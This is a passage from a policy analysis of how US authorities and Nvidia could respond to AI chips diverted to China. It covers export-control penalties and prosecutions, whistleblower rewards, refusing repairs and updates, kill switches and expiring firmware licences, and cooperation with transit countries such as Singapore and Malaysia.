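The buyer in Shenzhen is the most to blame but the hardest to blacklist, because BIS needs a name or at least an address. Officials would need a tip, a delivery record or a bank transfer to find either.

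Even a perfect set of listings would leave all 600 chips running in Shenzhen. Their effect depends on what kind of company the data centre is. If it has paying customers and wants to grow, losing access to Nvidia's next chips could ruin it, and other operators would notice. If it was a shell that existed to place one order, its owners would lose little more than its name. Before 10 January they could start again with a wholly owned company that the listing does not cover. But for advanced chips, the new company's supplier would have to apply for a licence under the November rule, and BIS would have a chance to ask who was behind it.

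## The case for punishing exporters and sellers

BIS can put only foreign companies on the Entity List, and some of those companies were set up to place a single order. Many of the firms that sell AI servers for export are American. They have bank accounts and employees in the United States, so BIS can collect a fine from them and prosecutors can charge their staff without another government's help.

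Sellers also choose their customers. Before accepting an order for 125 Blackwell servers, a reseller can ask to see the buyer's electricity contract. If the buyer's site has far less than the 1.75 megawatts the servers can draw, the buyer probably doesn't plan to run them there. BIS guidance from May 2025 lists warning signs for chip sales, including a data centre that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and space. Checking before a sale costs much less than tracing the servers afterwards.

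A seller that asks awkward questions may lose the sale to one that doesn't, and supporters of heavy fines want to make it unprofitable to skip those questions. Suppose the reseller in the invented Shenzhen case sold the 75 missing servers for $22.5 million and made a 10 percent profit, or $2.25 million. The largest civil fine for a sale of that size is $45 million, so a 5 percent chance of paying it would cancel the expected profit. A smuggler making a 50 percent profit on the same sale would still expect to make money unless the chance was at least 25 percent, and he may have no assets to pay with. Fines should therefore work best on established companies with thin margins, while deterring smugglers probably requires the threat of prison.

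Kessler (2026) told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business – not a reason to change behavior". He said larger penalties had changed this, but gave no evidence of how companies now screen their buyers.

### Intent, knowledge and wilfulness

A company can owe a civil penalty for exporting without a required licence even if it made an honest mistake. BIS only has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the goods needed a licence and that the company exported them without one. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 1993, in a case against Iran's national airline.

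An unlicensed sale to a Malaysian-owned data centre was usually legal before 19 November 2026, so the reseller's liability depends on where the servers were really going. Under the EAR, an export sent through one country to another counts as an export to the final country. If the 75 servers left the United States with onward shipment to Shenzhen already arranged, BIS could treat the sale as an unlicensed export to China, even if the reseller believed the paperwork. If the data centre ran the servers for a year and then sold them to a Chinese buyer, the data centre made the illegal reexport and the reseller may have done nothing wrong.

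Some violations, such as those of General Prohibition Ten, do require knowledge. The November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies also depends on what the exporter knows. The EAR defines knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out.

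BIS publishes a list of warning signs that sellers must resolve before shipping if they notice them. They include a buyer who refuses routine installation or training, a freight company named as the final destination, and an offer to pay cash for something that buyers normally finance. Telling the sales team not to ask questions is no defence, because BIS treats that as avoiding the facts.

In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt. This means proving that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation forbade it. A salesman who was fairly sure that the servers would end up in Shenzhen, but honestly thought this was legal, had knowledge of the facts but did not act wilfully. He should not be convicted, though his employer could owe a fine.

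### The maximum penalties

In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony to Congress as BIS's head of enforcement, Peters (2026) put the maximum civil penalty under ECRA at twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For the 75 servers, worth $300,000 each and $22.5 million in total, the maximum is $45 million whether BIS counts one violation or 75. The fixed sum matters only for transactions worth less than about $187,000, such as a shipment of spare parts.

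BIS does not have to ask for the maximum. Under penalty guidelines that it revised in 2024, the starting point depends on how serious the case is and whether the company reported itself before officials found out. For the Shenzhen servers, the guidelines would give these starting points:

| | Company reported itself | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $11.25 million | Up to $22.5 million |
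| Egregious case | Up to $22.5 million | Up to $45 million |

BIS then adjusts the penalty for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. A location flag gives the reseller a reason to report quickly, because the reseller may lose the discount for coming forward if Nvidia's report reaches BIS first.

The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine for each violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A court can also order forfeiture of the proceeds of the crime and property used to commit it. If convicted, the reseller could forfeit the whole $22.5 million it received, not just its profit.

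BIS can also deny a company's export privileges. In April 2018 it cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from US goods for breaking an earlier settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Commerce lifted the order in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. BIS often suspends a denial order as part of a settlement and keeps it as a threat. When the disk drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei, it also accepted several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order. A server maker under such an order could lose its entire foreign business if it broke the rules again.

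### Who could owe the $45 million

The maximum penalty applies separately to each party that broke the law, so BIS could in principle seek up to $45 million from the reseller and another $45 million from the data centre.

If the reseller is American and exported the servers itself, it is the most likely to pay a penalty, provided BIS can show that the servers were bound for China from the start. If it sold them under a licence, it would also be responsible for meeting any licence conditions. If the data centre received the servers and sent them on, it is the most likely to owe the penalty, but collecting from a company in Malaysia is much harder.

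The case against the server maker is weaker. If it sold the machines to an American reseller inside the United States, it did not export them, and BIS would have to show that it knew about the diversion or helped with it. The same goes for Nvidia, which is one step further up the supply chain. A freight firm could owe a penalty for its own conduct, such as knowingly filing a false destination. The buyer in Shenzhen could be liable for causing the violation, but BIS doesn't know who it is.

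### What the cases so far have proved

The largest recent fines were for exports other than AI chips. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, settled for $252 million over machines it had exported through its Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, which was on the Entity List. Peters called the amount a statutory maximum, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million. No court tested BIS's account, because the company settled.

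Cadence Design Systems sells software that engineers use to design chips. BIS fined it $95 million for exports to organizations on the Entity List, mainly a Chinese military university that used another name. In July 2025 Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy, bringing its civil and criminal payments to more than $140 million. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew the customer's identity and hid it from the company's compliance staff. The case shows chip sellers that a company can be liable for what a few employees of a foreign subsidiary know.

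Kessler also cites a $36 million settlement with Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software that reached a listed company. The case of Exyte, an engineering firm that builds chip factories, is closer to the Shenzhen example. Peters says Exyte paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies inside one country. The case shows that BIS will sometimes fine a company for losing control of goods after delivery.

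The cases about AI chips are criminal prosecutions, mostly of individuals. Prosecutors have brought at least five since late 2025:

| Federal district | What prosecutors say was involved | Route | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Texas | At least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, exported or nearly exported | False labels and shipping papers | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two more men that December |
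| Middle Florida | 400 A100 chips exported, and later attempts with H100s and H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people indicted in November 2025 |
| Northern Georgia | An order for 750 servers worth about $170 million | Thailand | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Southern New York | $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million went to China within weeks | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Three people indicted in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
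| Central California | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | One man indicted and arrested in autumn 2026 |

The Texas guilty pleas came from Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. Prosecutors announced them on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. The policy change did not excuse Hsu, who had no licence when he shipped the chips, but a defence lawyer could use it to argue for a lighter sentence.

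In the Florida case, prosecutors said the defendants bought chips through a company registered as an estate agent that had never sold any property. According to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), one of the Georgia defendants, an Atlanta man, allegedly ordered the servers from a California supplier on behalf of a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of the 750 servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China.

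The New York case, over the alleged shipments in unmarked boxes, has gone furthest against people inside the industry. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy (to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States) and one of obstructing justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Super Micro was not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

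Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw, who denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The judge moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro, according to one report (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). The court will sentence Sun on 8 September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Super Micro said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme.

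The cases only indirectly support the argument that fines make chip sellers more careful. The companies that paid the largest fines sold other technology, and the defendants in the chip cases are mostly brokers and owners of small firms. A large fine on a major seller of AI servers would be a better test.

### How a flag helps a prosecutor

A location flag can expose a lie about where servers are. In December 2025, according to prosecutors, Sun helped fill a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto them, and then lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect. If location software had still been running on the real machines and had placed them in China that day, the officer could have compared the serial numbers and found the same ones in both places.

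A flag can also give investigators grounds to ask a judge for a warrant to search emails and bank records. They can use the chip's serial number to find the order and the people who placed it, and the date of the move to decide which weeks of messages to read first.

Finding the chips can also change what the seller knows. Suppose Nvidia tells the reseller in January that 75 of the original 125 servers are in Shenzhen, and in February the reseller ships a second order of 40 to the same data centre. The reseller could claim ignorance about the first sale, but hardly about the second.

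The California prosecution shows how business records and emails can prove who arranged a move and what that person knew. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of selling servers to China while claiming that they were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites a $7.6 million purchase order for 27 servers and a packing list showing that they went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. An email like that is more useful to a prosecutor than a location estimate because it shows what its author knew.

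A defence lawyer would also challenge the flag. An expert would have to explain the timing method to a jury and rule out errors, and Nvidia might have to disclose details it would rather keep from smugglers. A prosecutor would want shipping records to support the flag.

### Sellers who were deceived

Punishment is hardest to justify when the seller was lied to. Lui allegedly gave false documents to the US manufacturers that supplied him, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that the companies in the five prosecutions often looked legitimate. Fining a manufacturer that a smuggler has tricked seems unfair, and it may do little good if the manufacturer had already made every reasonable check.

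Supporters reply that liability without fault gives sellers a reason to check more carefully than the paperwork requires. BIS can also send a warning letter instead of seeking a fine, and under its guidelines a good compliance programme counts in the seller's favour. An honest seller isn't criminally liable. This is a fair answer for a company that made real checks, although the company still has to rely on officials' good sense.

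Sellers have a reason not to install location software, because it may reveal violations of their own that they would otherwise never hear about. The legal definition of knowledge helps, since deliberately avoiding facts counts against a company, but it's difficult to prove that a seller deliberately avoided software it had no duty to use. Lower penalties for companies that report their own violations also help. A legal duty to check locations, as in the Chip Security Act, would do more, because sellers could no longer gain by staying ignorant.

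### Fines as a cost of doing business

A fine can make illegal sales unprofitable even for a company large enough to afford it. Applied Materials paid $252 million, which was less than 1 percent of its annual revenue of about $28 billion but twice the value of the illegal sales, so the company lost far more on them than it could have earned. Fines are a weaker deterrent when BIS settles for less than the maximum. Seagate's drives were worth about $1.1 billion, so the maximum penalty was about $2.2 billion. Seagate's penalty was $300 million, around 14 percent of that, and it could pay in instalments over five years.

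Peters told Congress that ECRA's penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared them with the penalties for arms-export violations, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction, and offered to work with the committee on a higher limit, but did not propose a figure. Adopting the arms-export figure would make little difference to the Shenzhen case if BIS treated the 75 servers as one transaction, because the current maximum of $45 million is already far higher. If BIS charged each server separately, the maximum would double to $90 million. A higher fixed sum would matter most for cheap goods and for services, where twice the transaction's value is small. To increase the maximum for large chip sales, Congress would have to raise the multiple of the transaction's value.

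Raising the maximum fine also does nothing to deter a shell company that can pay neither $45 million nor $90 million. Its owner has more reason to fear prison, and conspiring to violate ECRA carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

### Cases that take years

The New York scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment. If Liaw's trial starts in March 2027, jurors will hear about it almost three and a half years later. Nvidia has released two new generations of chips since the scheme began. The Georgia charges came in March 2026 and concern events in 2023, and Cadence's illegal sales started a decade before it agreed to plead guilty. Federal law generally gives officials five years to bring a case, so officials who learn of a violation late may have little time to bring charges.

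Punishment is a poor way to recover a particular chip or stop the next shipment. Blacklisting and denial orders are quicker. But charges can have effects long before a verdict. Super Micro cut ties with all three defendants within months of the indictment, and prosecutors asked a court to hold Lui without bail. News of an arrest can also prompt other sellers to check their customers before the case goes to trial.

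### Paying for tips

An employee who saw the emails or packed the boxes often has the evidence that flags lack. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects in fines that result from their information, or $4.5 million to $13.5 million on a $45 million fine. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each, so the rewards could be large.

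Foreigners could claim a reward, which matters because many witnesses work in Malaysia or Singapore. They could report anonymously, though Commerce could ask for their names before paying. Employers could not punish them for reporting, and anyone fired for it could sue in a US court for reinstatement and double back pay.

Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. The Chip Security Act has no such deadline. A technician's tip about the Shenzhen servers could therefore require Commerce to investigate, even though Nvidia's own report of the same flag would not.

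The bill has gaps that matter for chip cases. The information must be new to Commerce, so an employee who repeats a flag Nvidia has already reported would earn nothing, although he could still be paid for naming the person who moved the servers. Compliance staff, who are among the most likely to see a flag, generally cannot claim a reward unless they raised the matter inside the company at least 120 days earlier, or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting would prevent serious financial harm. Rewards come only from fines, so a whistleblower gets nothing if a court forfeits a smuggler's money but BIS never collects a fine.

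Tipsters can already report violations in other ways, including through a Justice Department pilot programme on corporate crime, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. The bill would add a programme specifically for export controls, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026. In late May it had not been assigned to a House committee or voted on in the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had already approved a companion version by 43 votes to 1, and that version's sponsor, Tom Kean, offered the text as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. The measure is not among the three on chips that Eastland says negotiators had cleared for the final defence bill by early December. Unless the unpublished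 text includes it anyway, the House must pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

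## The case for cutting off software updates and repairs

Fines and prison sentences punish the people who moved the chips, but the chips keep working for whoever bought them. A cutoff by the chipmaker is the only response that affects the chips. Nvidia and the server makers can refuse to repair them, update their software or help the engineers who run them. They can start the day a chip is flagged, without a court order or a foreign government's agreement. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list months before BIS blacklisted it, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. A smuggler can replace a lost reseller but not Nvidia, the only company that makes these chips and writes the software they depend on.

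The chipmaker could take four steps, but only the first two are possible today. Two of the four involve firmware, the low-level software that is stored on a chip and starts and controls it.

| Step | Does it exist today? | What happens to a chip already in China |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing warranty cover, repairs and engineering help | Yes | It runs until it has a fault the owner cannot fix |
| Refusing paid software and updates | Yes, but anyone can download many updates free | It runs, but slowly falls behind newer AI software |
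| Firmware that the owner must keep renewing | No, only as designs | It stops or slows down when its last licence runs out |
| Remote disabling | No, and Nvidia refuses to build it | It stops when the command reaches it |

### When refusing becomes a legal duty

A company that knows a chip has reached China illegally must stop servicing it unless BIS authorises an exception. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from selling, moving, storing, financing, using or "otherwise servicing" an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. GW Thompson Law, a US law firm, describes the provision as rather obscure and much more open-ended than the other nine general prohibitions. ECRA contains the same ban, according to *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*, so BIS could not abolish it by rewriting its regulations.

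The ban applies to the item itself, no matter who was to blame. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys a Blackwell chip legally and then sells it to a Chinese company without a licence. Nvidia did nothing wrong, but it is no longer allowed to repair that chip. BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement of the EAR, also applies the ban to people outside the United States, such as a freight firm in Hong Kong that knowingly forwards a faulty part.

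Knowledge has the same broad meaning here as in other export cases, and BIS's guidance on warning signs also applies. One slow reply to a location check would probably not give Nvidia knowledge of a violation, but it almost certainly would have knowledge if a Blackwell chip responded to a server in Hong Kong within a few milliseconds every day for a month. In cases between these two, the company would have to ask the customer for an explanation before doing any more work on the chip.

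A company that wants to keep dealing with the chip can ask BIS for permission, even if it had no part in the violation. It notifies the director of export enforcement and sends a request that describes the violation, the items and their value, the people involved and the work it wants to do. If BIS agrees, that work is no longer a violation. The permission does not excuse the original offence or replace a licence to move the chip to another country. Sending the chip back to the United States requires only a notice. So if a repair centre in Taiwan finds a module from a smuggled server, it can ship the module to California after telling BIS, but needs permission to repair it.

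The ban on servicing illegally exported goods does not lapse when US policy changes. After the United States ended its general embargo on Libya on 29 April 2004, companies still needed a special rule from BIS to service equipment that had reached the country illegally. The rule let them work on less sensitive items without a licence if they reported within 90 days how each item had arrived. More sensitive items needed a licence, which BIS was likely to grant for civilian uses and refuse for military or police ones. Anyone who had taken part in the original illegal export could not use the rule. No such rule exists for AI chips in China, so servicing an H200 smuggled there in 2025 still appears to be banned, although BIS has since made lawful sales of the same model possible.

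### What a chip needs from Nvidia

A data centre GPU can run for years without contacting Nvidia, and some owners run their servers with no internet connection. The GPU needs firmware, a driver (the program that lets the server's operating system control the chip) and CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools and libraries for running other programs on its GPUs, but these don't expire once installed. Cutting off updates and repairs therefore has no immediate effect on a diverted chip.

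The owner loses later security patches, bug fixes and speed improvements. The most serious loss is compatibility with new AI software. Nvidia released CUDA 12 in December 2022 and CUDA 13 in August 2025, and programs built for a new major version generally need a newer driver. An owner who could get no new software would probably notice little in the first year, but after two or three years it would be hard to run some of the latest programs without rewriting parts of them. A company that keeps running the same model on the same software might never notice.

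Cutting off repairs would matter sooner than cutting off software updates, because large groups of GPUs break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by the GPUs or their memory. At that rate, 600 chips would have around eight such faults in 54 days. Many need only a restart, but some need a new part. Warranty claims usually go through the server maker, so a cutoff works only if the server maker also refuses to provide repairs.

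Nvidia has said that it provides service and support only for authorised products, and that building data centres from smuggled ones makes no technical or economic sense. Buyers seem to disagree. Press reports in 2025 described independent shops in Shenzhen that repaired restricted Nvidia chips, and GZERO Media found from public records that Chinese research institutes and universities were still buying such chips in November 2026. The lack of official support may still lower the price buyers will pay.

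Paid software gives Nvidia a little more leverage. Nvidia sells subscriptions that bundle tested software with help from its engineers, and it can refuse or cancel them. Going without one would hurt a hospital or bank that relies on that help, but it would do much less harm to an AI company whose own engineers can work with the free tools.

### Free drivers

Nvidia publishes most of its drivers on a public website. The EAR generally does not cover published software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Nvidia has released part of its Linux driver as open source, and that part is probably outside the EAR. The rest is less certain because Nvidia attaches licence terms to it.

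A smuggled chip is subject to the EAR even if its driver is not, and General Prohibition Ten forbids servicing the chip. An Nvidia engineer who emails a driver to someone he knows is running smuggled chips is probably breaking the rule, even if the driver is publicly available. The better reading is that posting the driver on Nvidia's website does not break the rule, because Nvidia does not know who downloads it or for which chip, and lawful owners need it too, including Chinese companies that bought permitted chips. The rule does not mention downloads, though, so a careful company would ask BIS.

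Nvidia could ask customers to sign in and give a chip's serial number before they download anything. It could also write new drivers that don't run on chips it knows were diverted. Either change would go further than the law appears to require. Neither would have much immediate effect on a smuggled chip, because its owner could keep using the old driver and people could still share files downloaded by someone who had signed in.

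### Nvidia's refusal to build a kill switch

A kill switch lets someone else disable a chip remotely. In the summer of 2025, just after the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and asked whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way around its security, according to PC Gamer. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely, according to a news report that Aggregoctt reposted.

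Nvidia denied it. A week later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to software for diagnostics, monitoring and security patches if customers knew about it and agreed. The post does not discuss repairs to smuggled chips.

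The post was also aimed at Washington, where Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters reported in May 2025. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster said in November 2026 that he would propose the following year that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which each chip would have to verify before connecting.

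According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements of the Chip Security Act. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. The conversation was about finding chips, which is much easier than disabling them safely.

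Nvidia has since made its location software compulsory for some foreign customers. This is consistent with the blog post, because those customers know about the software and it cannot turn a chip off.

Congress has moved away from kill switches. The Senate's 2025 version of the Chip Security Act directed officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the bill. The House amendment of June 2026 cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside an approved area. But the amendment doesn't expressly forbid a kill switch. It also directs Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" and lets the department require stronger security mechanisms later.

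### Firmware that runs out

Some researchers have proposed chips that need a new licence from time to time, a measure between refusing repairs and using a kill switch. A regulator could stop a diverted chip by declining to issue its next licence, without sending it a command or knowing where it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these licences as temporary passwords that allow a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. The paper suggests them for exports to countries with a higher risk of theft or illegal resale.

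Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version:

1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence with the chip's own identity number and the regulator's digital signature.
2. It checks that the chip has not used that licence before. If there is no valid licence, the chip refuses to do any calculations.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip records it as used and starts counting clock cycles, the basic ticks by which a processor works.
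4. When the count reaches the limit, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At around 1.8 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100, the licence would last a little over six days. Short licences stop a diverted chip sooner but require more renewals. Each chip needs secure memory to record the licences it has used, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have spare room for only tens or hundreds of records. A chip with room for 100 that runs for five years would need licences lasting about 18 days each. A smuggler could also save up licences in advance, so before issuing more, the regulator would want proof that the chip had used its old ones.

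Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the main security features licensing needs, including checks that stop it from loading altered or outdated firmware. Petrie estimated that a working version would take about six months to develop and that deployment could begin within a year. He compared the task with Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, and thought licensing was probably simpler because the chip would not have to tell one kind of work from another. Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the mining limits from one of its graphics cards, and Petrie notes that a single faulty firmware release could similarly undo licensing on every chip that had not yet moved to a later version.

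Firmware that could stop a chip from working would do nothing about chips already in China, because their owners would have no reason to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, but a smuggler has already given up both. The design is therefore useful mainly for chips that leave the factory with it, and people with enough skill and equipment might defeat it even on those. Petrie argues that this would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar system, also meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips rather than to provide perfect security.

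The proposals disagree about who should be in charge. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have chips get regular authorisation from a "compute provider". Petrie would give the decision to a regulator, because a chipmaker might not want the bad publicity of turning customers down. This would also help Nvidia by letting it tell customers that it had no power to switch off their chips.

### Attackers, lost customers and wrong flags

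A mechanism that can disable a chip might also help an attacker disable it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an enemy who learned to exploit the mechanism could disable chips in government, military or hospital systems. Both the centre and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the following year, and only one commercial phone used it.

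This objection does not apply to the first two steps. Refusing to repair a chip adds nothing to it that an attacker could use. An expiring licence also differs from a kill switch, because the regulator needs no connection to the chip. Under Petrie's design, an owner with no internet connection could request a licence by email and load it by hand. Each licence could require signatures from several regulators, so a thief would need more than one key to forge one.

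An attacker who could block licence renewals, or corrupt the firmware that checks them, might stop a very large number of chips at once. Petrie also wants regulators to be able to withhold licences widely if an AI system turns out to be dangerous, a power that some buyers fear. He proposes that outside experts review and attack the design before its release, which is a sensible minimum.

Foreign customers might refuse to buy a chip that US officials could let expire. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over a feature that the company says does not exist, and a government would have more reason to worry if it knew the feature was real. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

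Supporters reply that tighter controls already reduce Nvidia's sales, as the November rule has in Southeast Asia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, argues in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that officials who cannot check where chips go must choose between broad restrictions and widespread diversion. A Malaysian company might well prefer a chip with a renewable licence to no chip. That argument is weaker for buyers in countries that face no restrictions. The regulator could limit the licences to high-risk countries, although customers elsewhere might wonder whether the requirement would later apply to them.

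A wrong flag does far more damage if it shuts down a chip than if it delays a repair. Suppose location software covers 100,000 chips in permitted countries and wrongly places one in every 1,000 of them in China, while correctly flagging 600 diverted ones. Officials would see 700 flags, of which 100, or one in seven, would be wrong. Refusing repairs for every flagged chip would inconvenience the owners of those 100 chips, who could clear up the mistake by showing an inspector their servers. Shutting the chips down could halt a customer's work, possibly a hospital's, before anyone had checked.

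A regulator could reduce this risk by warning the owner, slowing the chip before stopping it, and renewing the licence for a few weeks while somebody checks. These delays would also help smugglers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that would have ruled out disabling a chip "without due process", and an owner would need at least a quick way to appeal. With a fair appeal and a short delay, there is a reasonable case for renewable licences on new chips going to high-risk countries. The case for a kill switch that somebody can trigger at any moment is much weaker, because it would bring all the security problems and stop a chip only a few days sooner than a short licence would.

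### The servers in Shenzhen

In the hypothetical case, location software reports every day that 75 of the data centre's 125 servers are in Shenzhen, so Nvidia could hardly claim not to know. Nvidia would record the serial numbers, stop all support for those machines, and tell the server maker and the reseller. Once they had read the message, General Prohibition Ten would apply to them too.

The 50 servers still in Malaysia are harder to judge. If the data centre lied on a licence application to obtain the 125 servers, the violation covers all of them, and Nvidia needs BIS's permission to service any. If the original sale was lawful and the data centre later sold 75 servers to Shenzhen, the violation may not cover the other 50. But spare parts for those 50 could end up in the other 75, so Nvidia should ask BIS before sending any.

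Cutting off updates and repairs would change nothing in Shenzhen at first. If 5 percent of the 75 servers failed for good each year (an invented figure), about 64 would still be running after three years, or more if the owner used the broken ones for parts. Under an 18-day licence installed at the factory, all 600 chips would stop within 18 days of the last renewal, unless the owner had saved up licences or found a way round the check. A buyer who knew this would probably pay much less for the chips or not buy them.

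Refusing repairs may be more immediately useful as a source of evidence. An owner in Shenzhen is unlikely to return a faulty part under its own name, but the part carries a serial number. If a trading company in Hong Kong sends it to a repair centre, investigators can question the company and trace its bank account, which could lead them to the buyer.

Cutting off the servers also warns the owner that somebody has found them. The owner may then delete the location software, which would end the daily reports. Investigators might prefer that Nvidia keep collecting those reports for a few weeks while they look for the people involved. Monitoring chips that Nvidia knows are in China illegally could count as servicing them, so the company should get BIS's permission before it agrees.

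## The case for working with the country the chips passed through

Most of the evidence about who moved the 75 servers in the Shenzhen example is in Malaysia. The data centre has its delivery receipts and gate logs there, the freight firm has its bookings, and a Malaysian bank may have a record of who paid. BIS cannot demand any of these records, but Malaysian police and customs officers can search premises, question staff, seize goods still in the country and prosecute people in a local court.

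Authorities in the transit country can also seize the chips before they leave. Malaysian customs can hold a container at port on the day a tip arrives, but once the servers reach Shenzhen, nobody there has a duty to send them back. Local prosecutors don't need to extradite suspects who live in their own country, whereas one of the three men indicted in New York over the Super Micro servers is still a fugitive.

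Singapore has tried this. In late February 2025 its police and customs officers raided 22 places and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. They accused two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, of conspiring to mislead the server suppliers, Dell and Super Micro, by saying that the machines would go only to authorised users, and Li Ming, a Chinese citizen, of falsely naming a Singapore company as the final user. The case involves about $390 million. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that he did not know whether they had stayed there.

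In May 2025 the court adjourned the case until August while investigators continued their work, much of which depended on information from abroad. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed was also still open the day after BIS blacklisted the company, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore is working with the United States to enforce the chip controls.

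### Which crime local police can charge

Breaking US export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore or Malaysia. The United States adopted its AI chip limits on its own, rather than through the international groups that agree on common export lists. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that it has no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it would not condone companies that use Singapore to evade them.

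The fraud charges, which carry a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, avoid this problem because the alleged crime is lying to Dell or Super Micro. But prosecutors have to show that the buyer lied, and a data centre that decided to resell its servers only after a year of use may never have told the supplier anything false.

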